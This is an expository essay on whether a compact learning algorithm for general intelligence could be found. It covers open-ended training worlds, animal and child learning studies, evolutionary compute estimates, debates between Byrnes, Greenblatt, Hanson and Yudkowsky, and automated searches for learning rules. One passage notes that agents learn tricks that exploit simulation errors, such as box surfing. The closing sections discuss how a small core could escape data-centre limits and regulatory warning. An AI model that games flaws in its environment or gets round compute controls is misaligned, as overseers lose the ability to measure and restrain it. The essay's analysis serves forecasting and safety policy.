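1. Copy courses whose walkers already reach the end, and change the copies at random, for example by widening a gap or raising a stump.
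2. Keep a new course only if the walker from the original course scores between 50 and 300 on it, which rules out courses that are hopeless or too easy.
3. Improve each walker on its own course by trying 512 slightly different sets of weights and moving towards the better ones.
4. From time to time, try the walkers on one another's courses. If a visitor does better than the course's own walker, a copy of the visitor takes over.

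A walker solves a course by reaching the end with at least 230 points. Wang and colleagues tested whether the changing courses mattered by training new walkers directly on three courses that POET had solved, using only step 3. The best scores in five attempts were 18, 40 and 14. Walkers lost 100 points for falling, so these learned to stop in front of the obstacles. A planned series of courses leading up to the target also failed when the target was hard.

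POET solved none of the courses in its hardest class when it couldn't move walkers between courses (step 4). In one run with these moves, a walker on flat ground had learned to shuffle along in a crouch. POET copied it to a course with stumps, where the copy kept stumbling until it learned to stand up. The upright walker then replaced the crouching one on the flat course and eventually scored 349. The crouching walker reached only 309 with the same amount of training.

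The learning rule was the same throughout, so the sequence of worlds made the difference between failure and success. But the walkers only learned to walk. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2020), in *Enhanced POET*, also found that the original program ran out of new courses after about 20,000 rounds, because it could combine only a few kinds of obstacle with fixed shapes. When they used a small, growing neural network to generate the ground instead, the program kept producing new challenges for all 60,000 rounds. They still expected it to run out eventually, since there is a limit to what a two-legged walker can physically cross.

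The 2020 version also judged whether a course was new in a more general way. The original program compared features chosen by people, such as stump height. The 2020 version ranks the walkers on each course and counts a course as new if it suits different walkers. In a test on the original kind of course, this method needed about 82% more computation to produce the same variety, but it could work in other worlds because its rule doesn't refer to obstacles.

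### Hide-and-seek

Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, used competition to supply the new challenges. Their agents at OpenAI played hide-and-seek in a simulated space with boxes, ramps and walls. The hiders got a reward of 1 at each step if they were all out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers got the opposite. Nothing rewarded them for touching a box or a ramp. The agents went through six stages:

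1. The seekers chased and the hiders ran away.
2. After about 25 million games, the hiders built forts out of boxes and locked them in place.
3. After another 75 million, the seekers used ramps to get over the walls of the forts.
4. Ten million games later, the hiders dragged the ramps to the edge of the play area and locked them there.
5. By 380 million games, the seekers had learned to climb a locked ramp onto a box and "surf" the box to the fort.
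6. The hiders learned to lock every box before building.

Box surfing surprised the researchers. It worked because the simulation let a player push itself along while standing on a box it was holding.

Baker and colleagues also trained agents in less varied worlds. The table gives four of the seven versions they tried:

| Players per team | Boxes | Starting positions | Walls and rooms | Stages reached |
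|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 3 to 9, random shapes | random | random | 6 |
| 1 | 7, fixed shapes | random | random | 6 |
| 1 to 3 | 3 to 9, random shapes | random | none | 4 |
| 1 | 7, fixed shapes | fixed | none | 2 |

The rooms mattered a great deal, but as long as there were rooms, varying the boxes did not change the number of stages. A world can therefore contain a lot of variety from which an agent learns nothing new.

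The skills did not carry over well to other tasks. Agents that had played hide-and-seek took five tests in the same simulated world. On three, they learned faster and scored higher than both comparison groups, but the gains were small. They learned to build a shelter slightly more slowly than agents starting from scratch. Agents from the first stage, which had never used a tool, did about as well on the building tests as agents from later stages. Baker and colleagues thought the game had little room for strategies beyond the six.

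People also made the problem easier than it looks. The agents received a list of the positions, speeds and sizes of the objects in view, so they didn't have to learn to see. They could grab or lock an object with a single command. During training, the part of the system that estimated future reward received information about the whole play area. Without this information, the agents never got past the third stage.

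### Ten trillion trillion trillion games

POET changed the ground and hide-and-seek changed the opponents. In 2021 DeepMind changed both, along with the goals, in a three-dimensional world called XLand. Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, built every goal out of simple relations, such as being near, on or holding something. Hide-and-seek takes two lines:

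```
seeker's goal:  see(me, opponent)
hider's goal:   not(see(opponent, me))
```

Combining about 200 such relations gives more than 10³⁷ two-player games, and a playing area of nine by nine tiles can have more than 10¹⁶ layouts. XLand is simpler than these numbers make it sound. Picking one game out of 10³⁷ takes only about 123 bits, so the rules for generating all of them can be short.

The agents did not learn well when the tasks came from a fixed mixture, so Stooke and colleagues kept changing the mixture to suit what the agents could do. They also trained several generations of agents, each of which began by imitating the previous one. After training on 700,000 games, the final agent earned some reward on every test task that people could solve. It could also play forms of capture the flag and tag that it had not trained on.

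Earning some reward is a low bar, because an agent only had to satisfy its goal on one of the 900 steps in a two-minute game. When the agent reached its goal by trying things at random until something worked, it showed useful persistence rather than understanding. Training for another 100 million steps on a new task greatly improved its score. This took about 30 minutes of computing but equals five months of nonstop play at XLand's speed.

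DeepMind's next agent, AdA, could learn a new task far more quickly. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), its weights stayed fixed during the test, and it learned by remembering its earlier attempts. The researchers compared it with people on 30 hand-designed tasks kept out of its training. Both AdA and the people improved with practice on most of the tasks, and AdA often improved at least as fast in the early attempts. Like a language model that learns a game from its notes, AdA needed long, slow training on other tasks to gain this ability. The test tasks also came from the same kind of world as its training, so the result doesn't show how AdA would do in a different one, such as a kitchen.

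### Worlds that a model generates

People wrote the building blocks of all these worlds, but Genie 3, which Google DeepMind announced in August 2025, learned from video how to generate worlds. A user types a description, and the model generates a scene that responds to the user's movements at 24 frames a second. At launch, a scene stayed consistent for a few minutes, which is enough time to practise a short task such as finding a door but too little to learn a trade. The generated worlds also reproduce any errors in Genie 3's model of physics.

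Later that year, Google DeepMind tested an agent called SIMA 2 in some of these scenes. *SIMA 2* (Bolton, Lerchner and colleagues, 2025) presents it as a generalist agent for virtual worlds that follows spoken or written instructions, plays commercial video games it has not seen before, and can improve through its own play. However, the agent is built on Gemini, Google's large language model, which also proposes tasks for it and judges its attempts. Gemini's training already supplies information about what a campfire or a ladder is for, so the agent's success is evidence about what a trained model can learn. It doesn't show how far a small core could get without one.

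### The era of experience

In their essay "Welcome to the Era of Experience", Silver and Sutton call for a change in where machines get their knowledge. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round to build superintelligence*, they predict that experience will become the main way AI systems improve and will eventually far exceed the supply of human data. Agents would use world models and keep adapting for months or years. Sutton (2025) described the same shift to an audience in Edmonton in *The Era of Experience & The Age of Design*.

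AlphaProof, a DeepMind system and one of the essay's examples, reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated about 100 million more by attempting proofs and having a program check each step. A proof checker is an excellent environment, and few other subjects have anything like it. Its rules are short, there are always more problems to try, and it rejects invalid proofs even when they sound convincing.

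AlphaProof's results have been measured, but the companies that want to apply the idea to everything have mostly announced plans. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* reports that Silver registered his company, Ineffable Intelligence, in November 2025. FrenchWeb's *Reinforcement learning vs LLM, INEFFABLE INTELLIGENCE lève 937 millions d’euros* puts its first funding round at €937 million. In September 2026, Kahn (2026) reported in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* that the company was worth $5 billion and had taken on six more people as cofounders, including Junhyuk Oh, who led the work on the machine-made learning rule DiscoRL, and Wojciech Czarnecki, who worked on XLand. None of these reports gives a test score for an agent.

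Jerry Tworek, who helped develop OpenAI's reasoning models and founded Core Automation, also thinks continuous learning is one of the last missing pieces. At Oak Lab, Sutton and Javed want agents that never stop learning from their own experience. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* reports Sutton's view that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" with the ideas behind his method of resetting little-used units. The published experiments with that method mainly showed that a network could keep learning new tasks, which is different from remembering old ones.

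### Through the eyes of a chick

If a machine needs 100 million games to learn, its learning rule may be poor, or its environment may offer less to learn from than an animal's does. To tell these explanations apart, the psychologist Justin Wood and his colleagues gave animals and machines nearly the same experience.

Chicks can live from hatching in a chamber where a computer controls what they see. In 2013 Wood reported raising chicks in chambers where the only object was a virtual one turning through a 60-degree range on a screen. In their second week, most of the chicks could recognise the object from angles they had never seen.

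Wood's group then built a copy of the chamber in a video game engine and moved a virtual camera around in it. In 2023 Lalit Pandey, Samantha Wood and Justin Wood trained vision transformers, a general type of image network, on about 80,000 pictures from this camera, equal to a little over two hours of viewing at ten pictures a second. The networks had no labels and no built-in knowledge of objects. They learned to produce similar descriptions for pictures taken a fraction of a second apart, which usually show the same thing. They could then tell the objects apart when they were shown from new angles, as the chicks could.

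This is some of the best evidence that a general learner can do an animal's task with an animal's data. But the researchers used labelled pictures to train a small additional program to read the answer from the network's description, whereas a chick has to use what it sees to decide where to walk. Wood's group trained complete agents that moved around the virtual chamber and learned by reinforcement, with a built-in reward for curiosity. These agents came to prefer the object they had grown up with, much as chicks do, but they tended to recognise it only from familiar angles, while nearly all the chicks could also recognise it from new ones. The two results suggest that the images contain enough information for this task, but that a general learner that has to choose its own views doesn't yet use them as well as a chick does.

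An environment can teach something important even if it contains very little, as the chicks' world did, but it needs the right structure. Learning that things persist from one moment to the next is easier when they change smoothly. In 2018 Justin and Samantha Wood reported that chicks raised with a smoothly changing object learned to recognise it from new angles, while chicks that saw it jump between views did worse.

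### Through the eyes of a child

Wai Keen Vong and colleagues tried something similar with a child's first words in a 2024 *Science* paper. An Australian boy had worn a head-mounted camera for a few hours a week between the ages of six and twenty-five months. The researchers used 61 hours of the recordings, about 1% of his waking time. These contained some 600,000 video frames and 37,500 transcribed remarks, mostly by his parents.

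The program has one network for images and another for words. Training makes the two networks' descriptions more similar when a frame and a remark came from the same moment, and less similar when they didn't. If "ball" is often said when a ball is in view, the program learns to connect the word with how a ball looks, even though each remark contains other words and each frame contains other things.

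Vong and colleagues tested the program by giving it a word and four frames from the child's own recordings, only one of which showed what the word named. It chose correctly 61.6% of the time on 22 words, where guessing would score 25%. CLIP, which OpenAI had trained on 400 million captioned pictures, scored 66.7% on the same test. The program trained on the child's recordings scored only 34.7% on 64 words when the pictures were unfamiliar and showed single objects against a plain background.

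General learning rules and a very small amount of experience can thus be enough to connect words to things, at least for common nouns. That counts against the idea that a child needs special code for it. But people had transcribed the speech, so the program didn't have to find words in a stream of sound, and the pictures came from a boy who turned his head towards whatever interested him. His drives, and his parents' habit of naming what he was looking at, had already helped select what the program learned from. A two-year-old also asks for things and says words like "more" and "gone", whose meanings no single frame can show.

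### Generations of agents

Cook (2024), in *Artificial Generational Intelligence*, asked whether populations of simple agents could build up knowledge over generations, as people do when children learn from their parents. In simulated tasks, such as finding a series of goals in the right order, each new agent could watch a member of the previous generation and also try things for itself. Agents were rewarded for doing the task and got no extra reward for imitating.

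The trials took two forms. In one, each generation lasted for a single episode and the weights stayed fixed. Agents passed on what they had stored in memory, such as where the goals were in a particular world. In the other, each generation was a new network that had to be trained, and agents passed on a skill. Cook compares the two forms to the accumulation of knowledge and of skills in human societies.

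Suppose a task has twelve steps and an agent can discover three in a lifetime. If each generation copies its teachers and then explores, the fourth generation knows all twelve. Agents that only copy can't get ahead of their teachers, and agents that only explore have to start again each generation, so both still know three. Cook found that gains built up over the generations only when training balanced learning from others with learning alone. When gains did build up, later generations also did better than a single agent given the same total experience in one long life. Starting afresh may have kept the new networks able to learn, as resetting little-used units does.

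These agents accumulated only a few facts or one skill in small worlds, and they had no language, tools or written records. The experiment therefore reproduces the way culture is passed on, but leaves out most of what culture contains. It supports the idea that a simple learner can benefit from earlier generations.

### What makes a world rich enough?

The number of possible tasks in a world is a poor guide to how well a learner will do there. The successful worlds ranged from the chicks' single object to XLand's more than 10³⁷ games. In all of them, the learner usually had something within reach to learn next. POET discarded courses that were too hard or too easy, the hide-and-seek teams improved together, and XLand's mixture of tasks was adjusted as the agents progressed. When DeepMind kept that mixture fixed, the same learner learned much less in the same world.

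Each of these worlds also limited what was worth learning. Once the hiders had locked every box, the seekers had nothing left to try. A richer world would let agents use one skill to learn others, as people do with reading. It would also have to reward skills that are useful elsewhere, since agents learn whatever works in their own world, including tricks that exploit mistakes in the simulation.

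FrenchWeb lists building sufficiently rich environments among the unsolved problems facing Ineffable Intelligence, along with the cost of exploring them. Sutton and Javed's "big world hypothesis", as Sequoia Capital describes it, holds that the real world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator. If they are right, a learner can never finish learning, and one trained in a simulator will always have gaps in its knowledge.

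### Does the complexity move into the world?

Someone could make a learning program look small by putting the difficult parts into its environment. The rule here is to leave out whatever a child would also get, so the simulated physics in these experiments doesn't count as part of the core. It stands in for gravity and solid ground, although the engines that run it are large programs. The rules of the games, the rewards and the methods for choosing tasks do count, because engineers prepared them for the machine.

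In these experiments, those parts are fairly short. POET's first courses combine five kinds of obstacle, and XLand's goals have a simple grammar. Choosing a design also adds little information. If engineers try 1,000 versions of a game and keep the best, their choice contributes at most ten bits. So the researchers built little of the agents' skill into the environments. For example, hide-and-seek had no ready-made forts, and nobody at OpenAI knew beforehand that box surfing was possible.

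The total amount of code grows quickly if engineers build a separate world for every skill, as companies do when they make training tasks for language models. A better test of a small core is whether it can gain abilities its builders didn't plan for from a single generator of worlds, and then use them elsewhere. The hide-and-seek agents gained such abilities but mostly failed to use them elsewhere.

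A world with short rules has the same limitation as chess. An agent can discover good strategies there through long computation, but it can't find out how many legs an insect has or what "kettle" means. Those facts have to come from our world. Engineers can write them into a simulator, let a model like Genie 3 learn them from recordings, or have the agent read about them.

The remaining option is to let the agent learn in the real world, where no one has to code the physics or the culture, but where time can't be sped up. OpenAI's agents needed 31.7 billion time steps to reach the fourth stage of hide-and-seek, which took 34 hours in simulation. At XLand's speed of 7.5 steps a second, a single robot would need about 134 years to take that many steps.

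## How hard would a small core be to find?

The learning rules used in these worlds already existed when the worlds were built. Anyone looking for a better rule has to train each candidate before judging it. If training one takes a human lifetime's computation, about 10²⁴ FLOP, then as much computation as GPT-6 Astra's training run used would allow at most a thousand trials. Choosing the best of a thousand candidates provides only about ten bits of information about the rule, while a core of the size Carmack suggests contains 10⁷ bits.

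### The cost of evolution's search

Natural selection is the only process that has so far produced human-level intelligence, so it gives one measure of how much searching the job can take. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (TAI is transformative AI), estimated the computation in all nervous systems since the first animals with neurons:

6 × 10⁸ years ≈ 10¹⁶ seconds

10²¹ nematode worms × 10⁴ FLOP/s each = 10²⁵ FLOP/s

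10¹⁶ seconds × 10²⁵ FLOP/s = 10⁴¹ FLOP

Adding other animals to the worms would not change the total much, because animals with very few neurons are so numerous that together they do about as much computation as the animals with the largest brains.

| Computation | FLOP |
|---|---|
| One human lifetime | 10²⁴ |
| Training GPT-6 Astra | nearly 10²⁷ |
| Training a brain-sized network with the methods of 2020 (Cotra) | 10³¹ to 10³⁸ |
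| All nervous systems since the first neurons (Cotra) | 10⁴¹ |

At two dollars an hour for an H100 chip, 10⁴¹ FLOP would cost about 10²³ dollars, or roughly a billion years of world economic output. Cotra's range for a brain-sized network is wide because it depends on how long a learner must wait to find out whether an attempt worked, which she thought could plausibly be anything from a second to several years. Searching for a learning rule is near the slow end, because nobody knows how good a rule is until a learner using it has grown up.

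According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, John Crox compared Cotra's forecast with data from 2020 to 2025 and found that she had underestimated the yearly growth in effective compute, which combines spending, chip prices and better algorithms. Even so, 10⁴¹ FLOP is far out of reach.

She treats that figure as an upper limit because engineers can select directly for intelligence, while an animal's survival also depends on its teeth, its immune system and luck. But some of the assumptions behind it keep it low. At the top of Carlsmith's range for nerve cells, simulating one worm takes 3 × 10⁸ FLOP/s, which would multiply the total by 30,000.

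The figure also leaves out the animals' surroundings, as Nuño Sempere pointed out in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* (2022). A comment on the post suggests that this might not matter much. Giving each of 10 billion human-sized creatures its own graphics card, at 5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s per card, would take 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP/s, half as much as the worms' nervous systems. However, realistic physics is harder to compute than realistic graphics, and hands are only worth evolving in a world where objects bend, break and spill.

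As a check, Ahuja and Schmidt (*Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*) converted energy from the Sun into computation at the efficiency of a human brain or a human body, and got upper limits of 6 × 10⁴⁰ and 2 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP. These are close to Cotra's figure, but the result depends on how much sunlight is included. All the sunlight that reached Earth in 10¹⁶ seconds, converted at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for every 20 watts, gives about 10⁴⁷ FLOP.

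Even 10⁴¹ FLOP would be far too little for a blind search. A nematode generation lasts a few days, so about 3 × 10³¹ worms have lived in that time. That many random trials would cover every program of about 100 bits, but the functional part of human DNA holds 5 × 10⁸ bits. Natural selection got further because it could keep a small improvement and build on it. People looking for a core will need a similar way to tell that they are getting closer.

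### Could evolution just have been lucky?

Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom raised a deeper problem in "How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?" in 2012. Whether intelligent life evolves on one suitable planet in ten or one in a billion, everyone who wonders about it lives on a planet where it did evolve. Our existence is therefore biased evidence about how easily evolution produces intelligence. If the true rate is one in a billion, simulating evolution until it produced intelligence would take a billion runs on average, or 10⁵⁰ FLOP, and Cotra's figure would no longer be an upper limit.

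Philosophers disagree about how large the bias is. Under one rule of reasoning, the self-indication assumption, people should favour theories on which more observers exist, so our existence suggests that intelligence evolves easily. Under other rules, our existence is little or no evidence of this.

Shulman and Bostrom looked for evidence that the bias affects less. Octopuses and crows can both solve problems, but the last ancestor octopuses shared with us lived more than 500 million years ago and had at most a simple nervous system. Problem-solving therefore evolved from simple nervous systems more than once. Because people could exist without clever octopuses, the bias does less to explain this, and it probably wasn't a fluke. The evidence doesn't show that the first neurons were likely to evolve, or that the step from apes to humans was likely.

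The timing of human evolution suggests that the step from apes to humans did not involve many extremely unlikely changes. If several such changes all have to happen before a planet becomes uninhabitable, then on the rare planets where they do, they tend to be spread across the whole habitable period. Our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees only several million years ago, a small part of Earth's four and a half billion years. A builder who could match a chimpanzee's intelligence might therefore be close to matching a human's, but the timing doesn't show how hard it would be to get that far.

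### Byrnes's case for a sudden discovery

Byrnes expects people to find the core with far less effort than evolution needed. He argues in *Foom & Doom 1* that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" and that language models don't have it. In his view, companies compensate with enormous amounts of computation and engineering. In 2025 no AI system could found a company and grow it to a billion dollars in yearly revenue without human help, and he does not think language models ever will be able to.

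His model is again the human brain, since someone who wants to learn industrial design or operate a new kind of robot can work out how without a redesigned brain. He thinks that one AI design could be just as flexible. He made several forecasts, all of them openly guesses:

- Someone will probably discover the new kind of AI within 5 to 25 years.
- Once it does anything that looks like a step towards AGI, researchers will need only about 0 to 30 person-years of work to make it far better than people at nearly everything. *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario based on language models, allows millions of person-years for the same gap.
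- That work will take at most about two years, and possibly no time at all if a single training run covers the whole distance.
- Training will take a couple of weeks on perhaps ten H100 chips, and tens of thousands of groups around the world will be able to do it.

The 30 person-years don't include discovering the core, which he expects to be hard. He thinks most of the work comes before the results impress anyone. A language model gets useful quickly by imitating what people have written, but a learner that starts from nothing has to build its own understanding. He compares such a learner to AlphaZero, which was hard to bring to the level of a skilled player but then needed little more to become superhuman. A working core would also be easy to improve, because engineers could give it more artificial neurons, speed it up or copy it.

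### Why has nobody found it?

A common objection is that, given the money on offer, somebody would already have found a simple and much better method if one existed. Byrnes concedes that such sudden breakthroughs are rare, but he points to suitcases, which went without wheels for a long time, and to the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem that carried a million-dollar prize when he wrote. A proof can be short and still take more than a century to discover. The suitcase is a weak comparison because few people were looking for a better one. The mathematical example is closer, but it shows only that a short answer can stay hidden and gives no reason to think that a simple method for general intelligence exists.

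Researchers could also fail to recognise a good core. One reader pointed out that a human brain is nearly useless for reasoning without years of upbringing, so even a perfect copy of its learning rule would do nothing remarkable without a proper upbringing. Byrnes changed his wording in response, but he thinks a suitable upbringing would be easy to provide. His minimal version is a simulated world with blocks to stack and free access to the internet, especially YouTube. If a suitable upbringing is harder to provide than he thinks, a laboratory could test the right program and reject it.

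Another reader argued that the known designs have converged. Several alternatives to the transformer, such as RWKV and Mamba, match it without clearly beating it, which suggests that scale now matters more than design. But researchers tested these designs mainly on predicting text, so the limit they share may come from that approach. Byrnes notes that in a 2020 comparison, transformers and LSTMs, an older design, improved along different curves as computation increased. A very different learning rule could follow another curve.

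### Would partial versions come first?

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt made the most detailed reply to Byrnes. He expects a weak, inefficient version of any new method to appear before a good one. He thinks somebody with a far larger cluster would use a less efficient version to automate much of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superhuman system on a gaming card. Developers might also combine the new method with language models, which would make progress more gradual.

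Greenblatt reads the history of game-playing programs differently from Byrnes. From AlphaGo Zero's training record, he estimates that going from a skilled human player to far beyond the best one takes about 30 to 300 times as much computation. He also says that a 30-page guide could explain much of how modern language models work, although researchers needed many years to work it out. He sees about a 3% chance that a small team with fewer than 32 H100s goes from an unimpressive system to a superhuman one within two weeks, before a larger group builds powerful AI.

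Evolution gives this reply some support because it works by small changes. If the brain depends on twenty separate innovations, each was probably useful when it appeared, so a builder who had found ten of them should already have something that works. Another reader objected that engineers may find the parts in a different order. People developed steam engines gradually from cruder machines that ran, but somebody who copies a modern engine piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place.

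Byrnes accepts that partial versions will exist, but he thinks few people will notice them because language models already do far more. He also thinks that by the time one can do something language models can't, it will be nearly finished. His argument is plausible for products but less convincing for research. A program that learned about a new place as quickly as a mouse does would earn little money, but it would probably interest robotics laboratories.

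Language models may also reach AGI first. Greenblatt guessed in 2025 that if AGI arrives before 2035, there is about a 65% chance that it will come mainly from scaling them up. Byrnes doubts that they will even discover the new method, and expects them to be research tools, like a programming library or a search engine. If they do, he says, his concerns about the world afterwards would be the same.

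### Insight or accumulated content?

Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky had argued about much the same question on a blog in 2008, before their 2011 debate. Hanson thought a capable mind needs an enormous amount of content, meaning the facts, skills and small tools for dealing with particular situations. He admired Cyc, a project whose staff had been writing common-sense facts in a form of logic since 1984. He expected many groups to build up content and trade it, so that no single team would get far ahead.

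Yudkowsky expected a few deep insights to matter much more. A human brain is three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's and has a similar design, but only humans went to the moon. He thought Cyc's statements were mostly labels that the people who wrote them could interpret but the program couldn't. After DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go without human games in 2017, he said this was evidence against Hanson's view. Hanson replied that Go was one narrow task.

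Language models partly support both Yudkowsky and Hanson. A short general program does much better than hand-written facts, as Yudkowsky expected. But as Hanson would have predicted, the models are useless without vast amounts of content, and many companies have built similar ones within months of each other.

Attempts to explain the models' progress have had mixed results too. Researchers had estimated that better algorithms made AI training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested important innovations one at a time on small models and could explain less than a factor of 10 of the gain. They estimate that innovations they didn't test add less than another factor of 10. MIT FutureTech's summary, *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, attributes most of the gain to changes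 that help more as the amount of computation grows.

The switch from LSTMs to transformers is the main example. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes supposes that the transformer's advantage is ten times greater at 2025's scale than at 2018's. The usual way of measuring progress would then show a tenfold improvement in algorithms over those years, even if nobody had changed the algorithm.

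On this account, one good idea did much more than many small ones, which suits Yudkowsky. The data give Hanson something back. Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that a large part of what people call better algorithms is really better training data, although he relies on experience rather than detailed measurements. Byrnes gives a rough example. OpenAI spent about $43,000 on training GPT-2 in 2019, and Karpathy's nanochat later matched it for $73, which is about 600 times less. Byrnes suggests that the saving might break down like this:

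6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (better learning algorithms) × 2.5 (code better suited to the chips) × 8 (better data) = 600

Byrnes thinks that algorithms have improved less than tenfold since 2018, apart from the transformer and properly chosen settings for it. He thinks this suggests that once people have the right approach, they soon get close to the best it can do, so a new kind of AI would improve very quickly. If his estimate is right, it is some evidence that refining an approach is quick, but little evidence about how long people take to find it.

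### Programs that search for learning rules

A computer can try far more programs than a person can. But Byrnes told a reader that people had designed every large-scale learning algorithm in use, from the perceptron of the 1950s to the transformer, and had left only some of the settings to blind search. DiscoRL, a machine-made learning rule, is a partial exception.

In 2020 Esteban Real and colleagues at Google tried to search for learning programs with as little human guidance as they could. Their system, AutoML-Zero, built programs using only basic mathematical operations. It began with programs made of three empty functions: one to set up memory, one to predict and one to learn. It then repeatedly took the best program from a random sample, copied it with a random change and deleted the oldest program.

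The search rediscovered linear models and then small neural networks that learned by gradient steps. Its best program distinguished between pairs of photograph categories with 84% accuracy, compared with 82% for a simple hand-designed network. This shows that a computer can assemble real learning rules from very simple parts. But even on an easy task, good programs could be as rare as one in 10¹². People had also supplied the three functions, the list of operations, the tasks and the score.

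AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, replaces random changes with edits written by a language model. A separate program scores each version, and the best ones become the starting point for more edits. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two four-by-four tables of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The best general method, known since 1969, had needed 49. AlphaEvolve also made one part of Gemini's training code 23% faster, which cut total training time by about 1%.

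In early 2026 researchers applied the same approach to learning itself:

- Zun Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind had AlphaEvolve rewrite learning rules for games with hidden information, such as poker. One of the new rules beat leading hand-written ones in most of their test games.
- Karpathy released autoresearch, in which a language model edits nanochat's training code, trains a model for five minutes and keeps the change if the loss falls. In about 700 experiments over two days, it found some twenty improvements, which together cut the time to match GPT-2 from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

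People wrote the starting program for all these searches and chose the score. The language models that proposed the edits had learned from human code. A short program is still short however large the system that found it, but so far the searches have only improved known kinds of learner.

Quick tests may be part of the reason. A five-minute trial favours changes that help within five minutes, but many of the biggest improvements to language models help more at larger scale. In a small enough test, the transformer's advantage over an LSTM would look modest. A core that learned slowly at first and overtook the others only after ten years of experience would lose to them in every short trial. Longer trials would be fairer, but at 10²⁴ FLOP each, nobody could afford to run many.

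### Warning time and limits on data centres

If Byrnes is right, there would be almost no warning, because the important work would look like small experiments in obscure papers, which he thinks are hopeless to regulate. Governments could know what every large data centre was running and still miss a group with ten chips. Limits on chips might reduce how many copies of a finished system could run, but would not prevent somebody from training the first one. Safety tests would also be difficult, because a system that keeps learning might fail to understand something during the test and work it out a week later.

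He therefore wants researchers to solve the main safety problems before the new method looks important. A group that was well ahead and kept its algorithm secret could use its lead to test carefully, but he expects this would give it months at most.

Greenblatt thinks the earliest dangerous versions would need large clusters, so limits on data centres would delay them and give governments some time to react. How long the delay lasts depends on how fast the methods improve. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, an institute that works on the dangers of AI, forecasts that the computation needed to reach an existing level of ability will fall about twentyfold over the next year, with an 80% range from twofold to 200-fold. If it kept falling twentyfold a year, an ability that took 10²⁷ FLOP would need only the 10²⁴ of a human lifetime after 2.3 years. That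 would take ten years at twofold a year and 1.3 years at 200-fold. These figures are for language models, and a new method might behave quite differently.

Restricting research on algorithms without restricting computation would probably do little to slow progress. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out that many past improvements became more valuable as companies used more computation, so existing ideas can keep producing better results without new ones. For the same reason, limiting large data centres would also make it harder to discover which ideas work best at scale.

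If Hanson is right, people would have more warning than in either of these cases. Abilities would arrive piece by piece in many companies' products, and people could learn from failures while the systems were still limited. Controlling data would matter as well as controlling chips.

If language models in large data centres do the searching, limits on those data centres would slow the search but would be much less effective once a core was found. The weights of a model as large as DeepSeek-R1 take up hundreds of gigabytes, which a company can at least try to guard, but a core of 10⁷ bits is about a megabyte, small enough to send by email.
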